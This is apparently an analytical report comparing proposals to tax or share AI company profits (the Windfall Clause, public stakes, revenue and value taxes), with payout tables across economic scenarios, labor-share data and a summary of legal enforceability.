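Governments rely mainly on taxing work. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes rise. Assuming ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% when capital's share is one third and 18% when it is 80%. All US taxes together now raise about 25% of GDP, so with capital's share at 80%, even the best possible labor tax would no longer pay for the government.

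They would shift the burden to consumption, since people eventually spend their income wherever it came from. Replacing every US tax this way would require a consumption tax of about 37.5%. They support token taxes only on final consumers, because a tax on AI that businesses use would push them toward costlier ways of producing the same goods. That would exempt the AI service that replaced half the office's staff, which is the use Casar most wants to tax. The office's owners would pay only when they spent their extra profit, which for rich people might not be for decades.

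Other economists find some reason to tax business use of AI. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that taxing technologies that replace workers can steer inventors toward technologies that help workers, although this stops working once labor has lost most of its value. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests separate taxes for particular harms. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution are more skeptical. According to Leddy, they think a specific AI tax would slow adoption without raising enough to matter much to the national debt, and that Congress should reform the taxation of capital in general.

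Patel and Gordon are probably right about the money at today's revenue, but reforming all capital taxes would be much harder politically than adding a 3% levy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* also predicts that taxes on capital will need international cooperation in many cases, because capital moves between countries far more easily than workers do.

Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they earn, because a consumption tax would then miss most of the economy. They ask what share of that capital people should take each year through taxes. In their simplest model, the answer is the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. Governments could also tax rents at much higher rates, approaching 100% if they could identify them.

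## What each schedule would pay as AI's share of the economy grows

The schedules use different bases, so they are hard to compare unless applied to the same company. Suppose an AI company earns 0.5%, 3% or 15% of GWP before tax in three different economies. Even the smallest of these profits would be more than three times what any company earns now.

### The assumptions

- *GWP* is $128 trillion, as in the October IMF forecasts that Voronoi uses.
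- *Population* is 8.3 billion worldwide. The United States has 341.8 million people, of whom 269.8 million are adults, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026).
- *Profit margin* is 50% (assumed), the same as Larch's in year 6, so revenue is twice profit.
- *Market value* is 25 times profit before tax (assumed), or about 32 times profit after a 21% tax.
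- *Public funds* pay out 4% of the value of their shares each year (assumed).

| Economy | Profit | Revenue | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of GWP | 0.005 × 128 = $0.64tn | $1.28tn | $16tn |
| 3% of GWP | 0.03 × 128 = $3.84tn | $7.68tn | $96tn |
| 15% of GWP | 0.15 × 128 = $19.2tn | $38.4tn | $480tn |

With these assumptions, four of the five schedules take a fixed share of profit:

- 5% stake: 0.05 × 25 × 0.04 = 5% of profit
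- 50% stake: 0.50 × 25 × 0.04 = 50% of profit
- 3% revenue tax: 0.03 × 2 = 6% of profit
- 2.5% value tax: 0.025 × 25 = 62.5% of profit

Under the Windfall Clause's brackets, the payout is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004% of GWP in the 0.5% economy, 0.009 + (0.20 × 2) = 0.409% in the 3% economy, and 1.809 + (0.50 × 5) = 4.309% in the 15% economy.

### The payouts

Each cell gives the yearly total, then the amount per recipient.

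| Schedule | Recipients | 0.5% economy | 3% economy | 15% economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | everyone alive | $5.1bn; $0.62 | $524bn; $63 | $5,516bn; $665 |
| 5% stake | all Americans | $32bn; $94 | $192bn; $562 | $960bn; $2,809 |
| 50% stake | all Americans | $320bn; $936 | $1,920bn; $5,618 | $9,600bn; $28,088 |
| 3% revenue tax | all Americans | $38bn; $112 | $230bn; $674 | $1,152bn; $3,371 |
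| 2.5% value tax | American adults | $400bn; $1,483 | $2,400bn; $8,897 | $12,000bn; $44,483 |

The table splits every payout equally, but not all the plans would. The Windfall Clause does not specify who would receive the money, and Casar's bill would spend its revenue on jobs. The value tax row covers only Altman's company tax, not his land tax, and its payouts are in shares instead of cash.

When profit rises from 0.5% to 15% of GWP, the payouts from the two stakes and the two taxes rise in proportion, becoming 30 times larger. The Windfall Clause payout becomes 1,077 times larger. It starts out smaller than the payout from a 5% stake and overtakes it when profit reaches about 1.3% of GWP, or $1.6 trillion. It never overtakes the payout from the 50% stake, because its top rate is 50% and its lower brackets have lower rates.

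Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. The value tax would raise that much once the company's profit reached 4% of GWP, and the 50% stake would do so at 5%. The revenue tax would require profit of 42% of GWP and the 5% stake would require 51%, so neither could realistically fund a basic income from one company. The Windfall Clause would pay everyone in the world $1,000 a year if profit reached 19% of GWP.

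These figures hold GWP at its 2026 level. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects GWP of $158 trillion for 2031, which would raise every payout in the table by about a quarter at the same shares of GWP. An economy in which one company earned 15% of GWP might well be much larger than the 2031 projection.

### What happens if the price changes

The main weakness of schedules based on value is that their payments change with the company's share price even when its profit doesn't, which the fixed price of 25 times profit hides. In the 0.5% economy, the value tax raises $800 billion if investors pay 50 times profit and $200 billion if they pay 12.5 times, although the company earns $640 billion in both cases. The 5% stake would pay $64 billion or $16 billion. Payments under the revenue tax and the Windfall Clause would not change.

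In the 15% economy, a price of 25 times profit is also hard to believe. The company would be worth $480 trillion, about six times the value of all listed American companies today, and would have little room to grow. At 10 times profit, the value tax would raise $4.8 trillion instead of $12 trillion, and the 50% stake would pay $3.84 trillion instead of $9.6 trillion. The Windfall Clause would pay more than either, at $5.5 trillion.

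The taxes and stakes could also lower prices. If the value tax lowered the company's price by 45%, as in the earlier calculation for Altman's plan, it would raise $1.32 trillion in the 3% economy, or $4,893 per adult instead of $8,897.

A 4% draw is also more than most stakes would pay in dividends. When a company is worth 25 times its annual profit, 4% of its value is its entire profit for the year. If the company reinvested half of that and paid out the rest, the fund would have to sell 2% of its shares every year to cover the draw.

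### Payments compared with lost wages

In the office example at the start, workers lose $5 million in wages and the AI supplier takes in $1 million. At a 50% margin, the supplier makes a profit of $0.5 million, which adds $12.5 million to its market value. Each schedule would then replace only a small part of the lost wages:

- 5% stake: $25,000, or 0.5%
- 3% revenue tax: $30,000, or 0.6%
- 50% stake: $250,000, or 5%
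- 2.5% value tax: $312,500, or 6.25%

The Windfall Clause would pay nothing until the supplier's annual profit reached $128 billion. Because that profit is a tenth of the wages its AI replaces, workers would by then have lost $1.28 trillion a year, nearly 8% of what American workers now earn. The 20% rate would begin only after workers had lost $12.8 trillion a year, or 10% of GWP. At that point the company would owe $11.5 billion, less than a thousandth of the loss.

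The lag depends on how much the supplier can charge. If it charged $4 million to replace $5 million of wages, its profit would be 40% of the lost wages, and the clause would start paying once lost wages reached $320 billion. If competition instead halved the original $1 million price to $0.5 million, lost wages would have to reach $2.56 trillion. At the original price, a profit of 15% of GWP would require lost wages of 150% of GWP, which is impossible. Profits could therefore reach 15% of GWP only if AI suppliers keep a much larger share of the wages they replace as profit, or if AI adds a great deal of new output.

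Schedules based on company value would start paying soonest. At Anthropic's December 4 valuation of $1.66 trillion, a 50% stake with a 4% annual draw would pay $33 billion a year, and a 5% stake with the same draw would pay $3.3 billion. A 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $2 billion, and the Windfall Clause would pay nothing. But payouts based on value would shrink if share prices fell, which can happen just as people are losing their jobs.

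Another way to fix the timing is to use workers' income as the trigger. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests a surcharge on concentrated AI profits that takes effect only when a statistic based on workers' income turns negative. It would apply to large companies with substantial income from AI-related software, data centers or automation. The money would go to workers through refundable tax credits, with larger credits for those who have little wealth or work in exposed occupations.

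This trigger is better targeted than a profit trigger, and it wouldn't require the government to decide which tasks AI had automated. But the surcharge still taxes AI profits, so if the gains had gone to customers, it would raise little money even after the trigger was met.

### Who is capturing the gains so far

American workers' share of income was already falling before AI could have had much effect. Mint's *The big money in today’s economy is going to capital, not labour* reports that labor received 58% of the income from economic output in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to profits rose from 7% to 11.7%. A drop of 6.6 percentage points in a $32.64 trillion economy is about $2.2 trillion a year, which is more than the 50% stake would pay in the 3% economy.

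Other measures show the same decline. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labor's share of nonfarm business income fell from a peak of 66.2% in 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, the lowest in records going back to 1947. By September the share was 52.8%, and corporate margins were a record 14.9% of GDP, according to *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* (The News International, 2026).

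AI probably explains little of the fall in workers' share of income so far. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says that the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by only 33% (McGeever (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*).

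Factories show how automation can lower wages without causing mass unemployment. Workers received 66% of the value added by American factories in 1980, but only 45% by the 2000s. Many people who might once have found good factory jobs took lower-paid work elsewhere. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that automation can explain about half the fall in labor's share between 1987 and 2016. A payment tied to the unemployment rate, like Casar's, would have missed most of this decline. Consumers did get cheaper goods, though, and Tiffany Wilding, an economist at the investment firm Pimco, thinks AI could similarly lower prices in health care and business services.

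Much of AI developers' revenue goes to their computing suppliers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, according to 凤凰网's *AI红利究竟被谁吃了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is getting AI's gains. Anthropic has also promised to buy at least $269 billion of computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft over contracts that run into the 2030s, whether or not it uses the capacity. A stake in Anthropic gives the public a claim only on what is left after those bills.

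The cloud companies are not obviously winning either. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% in the third quarter, but the whole company spent $42.4 billion more cash than it generated over the previous twelve months. The chip maker Nvidia has done much better. Mint calculates that, after inflation, Nvidia is nearly 20 times as valuable and five times as profitable as IBM was in 1985, with about a tenth as many employees.

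Companies that use AI have seen smaller gains from it. 凤凰网 cites Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who found that profit margins and revenue per worker have risen at seven large American technology companies but have not risen similarly at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Some of the gains may have gone to customers or to the AI industry, or may not have arrived yet.

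The chip makers' profits may not last. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical model with no real-world data, finds that owners of computing capacity earn lasting extra profits only while that capacity stays scarce. If suppliers built enough of it, those profits would shrink, and customers or the owners of other scarce things, such as land, would gain. A schedule that named chip makers today could therefore target the wrong companies in ten years.

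### Nayebi's threshold for a basic income

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a model of the US economy to estimate how capable AI would have to become before its profits could pay for a basic income. In the model, machines do 42% of tasks and people do the rest. A number called *γ* measures how productive AI makes the automated tasks, and a *γ* of 1 represents automation as it was before AI. The model does not include new jobs that replace lost ones, and it does not predict when AI will reach any given level.

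The target is 11% of GDP, enough in 2024 to give every adult $12,000 a year. Running costs such as computing and safety take 60% of AI's income, and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, based on the effective federal tax rate on companies. The 60% is Nayebi's guess, based on estimates for OpenAI, and is close to the 55% that Anthropic spent on computing alone.

The calculation then runs as follows, using the paper's other inputs for saving, depreciation and growth:

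- Income from automated tasks when *γ* is 1: about 14.1% of GDP
- Part that reaches the public: 0.145 × 0.40 = 5.8% of that, or 0.82% of GDP
- Increase needed: 11 ÷ 0.82 = about 13.5 times
- Income rises with *γ*¹·⁵¹⁵, so the threshold is 13.5⁰·⁶⁶ = 5.6

AI would therefore have to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as before. If the government captured a third of the income instead of 14.5%, the threshold would fall to 3.2. Going from a third to full nationalization would lower it by less than that. Market power would also lower it, because large profits are easier to tax than low prices, though Nayebi does not treat that as a reason to want monopolies.

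The 5.6 figure is impossible because it requires AI to earn more than the whole economy. If the public receives 5.8% of AI's income and needs 11% of GDP, AI's income must be 11 ÷ 5.8 = 190% of GDP. Even if AI earned all of GDP, the public would get only 5.8% of it. With running costs at 60%, the government would have to capture at least 0.11 ÷ 0.40 = 27.5% of what remains to reach the target. The 3.2 figure is mathematically possible, since AI would earn 0.11 ÷ (0.33 × 0.40) = 83% of GDP, but people would then earn very little from work. A smaller payment of 5% of GDP, about $6,000 per adult in 2026, is possible at today's capture rate once *γ* reaches 3.3, when AI would earn 86% of GDP.

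The formula's treatment of AI capability is also questionable. The model assumes that automated and human tasks complement each other, so that when one becomes cheap, the other becomes more valuable. Under the usual treatment, better AI would shrink the automated tasks' share of income. Nayebi rejects that treatment because it would make AI look less important, and instead uses a form in which a higher *γ* always raises AI's share. But with the same capital and labor, a higher *γ* also lowers total output, which is odd for a measure of productivity. The model therefore assumes, rather than shows, that more capable AI means more income to tax.

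Even so, a low tax rate on AI's income could not pay for a large basic income, however capable AI became. The 50% stake captures enough profit to pass the 27.5% line, but the 5% stake and the 3% revenue tax fall far short of it.

### Everyone alive or only Americans

The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so the choice of recipients changes the payments more than most choices about rates do. In the 3% economy, the Windfall Clause pays $63 to everyone alive, and Americans together receive about 4% of the money, or $22 billion. If only Americans shared that money, each would get $1,532. The 50% stake pays each American $5,618, but it would pay $231 per person if everyone alive shared it.

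Americans produce about a quarter of GWP, which is a reason for even a US tax to take less than the company's whole profit. If the 3% revenue tax covered only US sales, and those were 25.5% of the total, it would pay $172 per American in the 3% economy instead of $674. But it would also apply to a Chinese company, which a share levy probably would not.

One argument for paying people in other countries is that they may have helped make the profits possible. Nayebi points out that AI's value may depend on workers, users, writers, energy and minerals in many countries, so the government that hosts a company is not the only one with a fair claim on that value. Nayebi suggests dividing taxes between countries by formula, taxing payments where customers are, or using international funds, but doesn't choose among them.

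Thirty-two countries account for 95% of world economic growth, and the IMF says the AI boom is widening the gaps, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that if AI could automate all work, a basic income would have to be run globally. A country with no AI companies and no wages left to tax could not fund one on its own.

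O'Keefe and colleagues add that sharing the money internationally could make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits. That seems plausible for the 15% economy, where the clause would pay $665 a person, more than many people in the poorest countries now live on in a year. A payment of 62 cents a person would probably have little effect on any country's foreign policy.

National plans have a practical advantage because a government already exists to collect and distribute the money. No world body can tax a company, so the only worldwide schedule here is a contract.

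### Who is bound, and what they have paid

The payouts in the first table assume that every schedule works as written. The legal position in December 2026 is much weaker.

| Schedule | Who is bound | Who can sue | Who can change it | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | nobody; any company that signs | the distributor | company and distributor together | $0 |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant | OpenAI | the Foundation; two state attorneys general can act for the public | the Foundation and OpenAI, whose boards overlap | $1bn in grants approved in the eight months to early December, several hundred million dollars of it paid |
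| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, by its own promise | stockholders, on narrow grounds; no beneficiary | Anthropic's board | about 850m shares moved into the fund; no known grants |
| Alaska's dividend | the state, but only by a yearly vote | residents, who lost in 2017 | legislature and governor | about $32bn from 1982 to 2025 |
| Altman's 2.5% tax | nobody; companies and landowners if enacted | the government, to collect | Congress | $0 |
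| OpenAI's 5% idea | nobody | nobody | the companies and the government | $0 |
| Sanders's 50% levy | nobody; AI companies if enacted | the government, to collect; companies, to challenge it | Congress | $0 |
| Casar's revenue tax | nobody; AI companies if enacted | the government, to collect | Congress | $0 |

Alaska has paid out far more than all the AI plans combined. The Windfall Clause is the only AI plan in the table that would give an independent outsider a contractual claim to a calculated sum.
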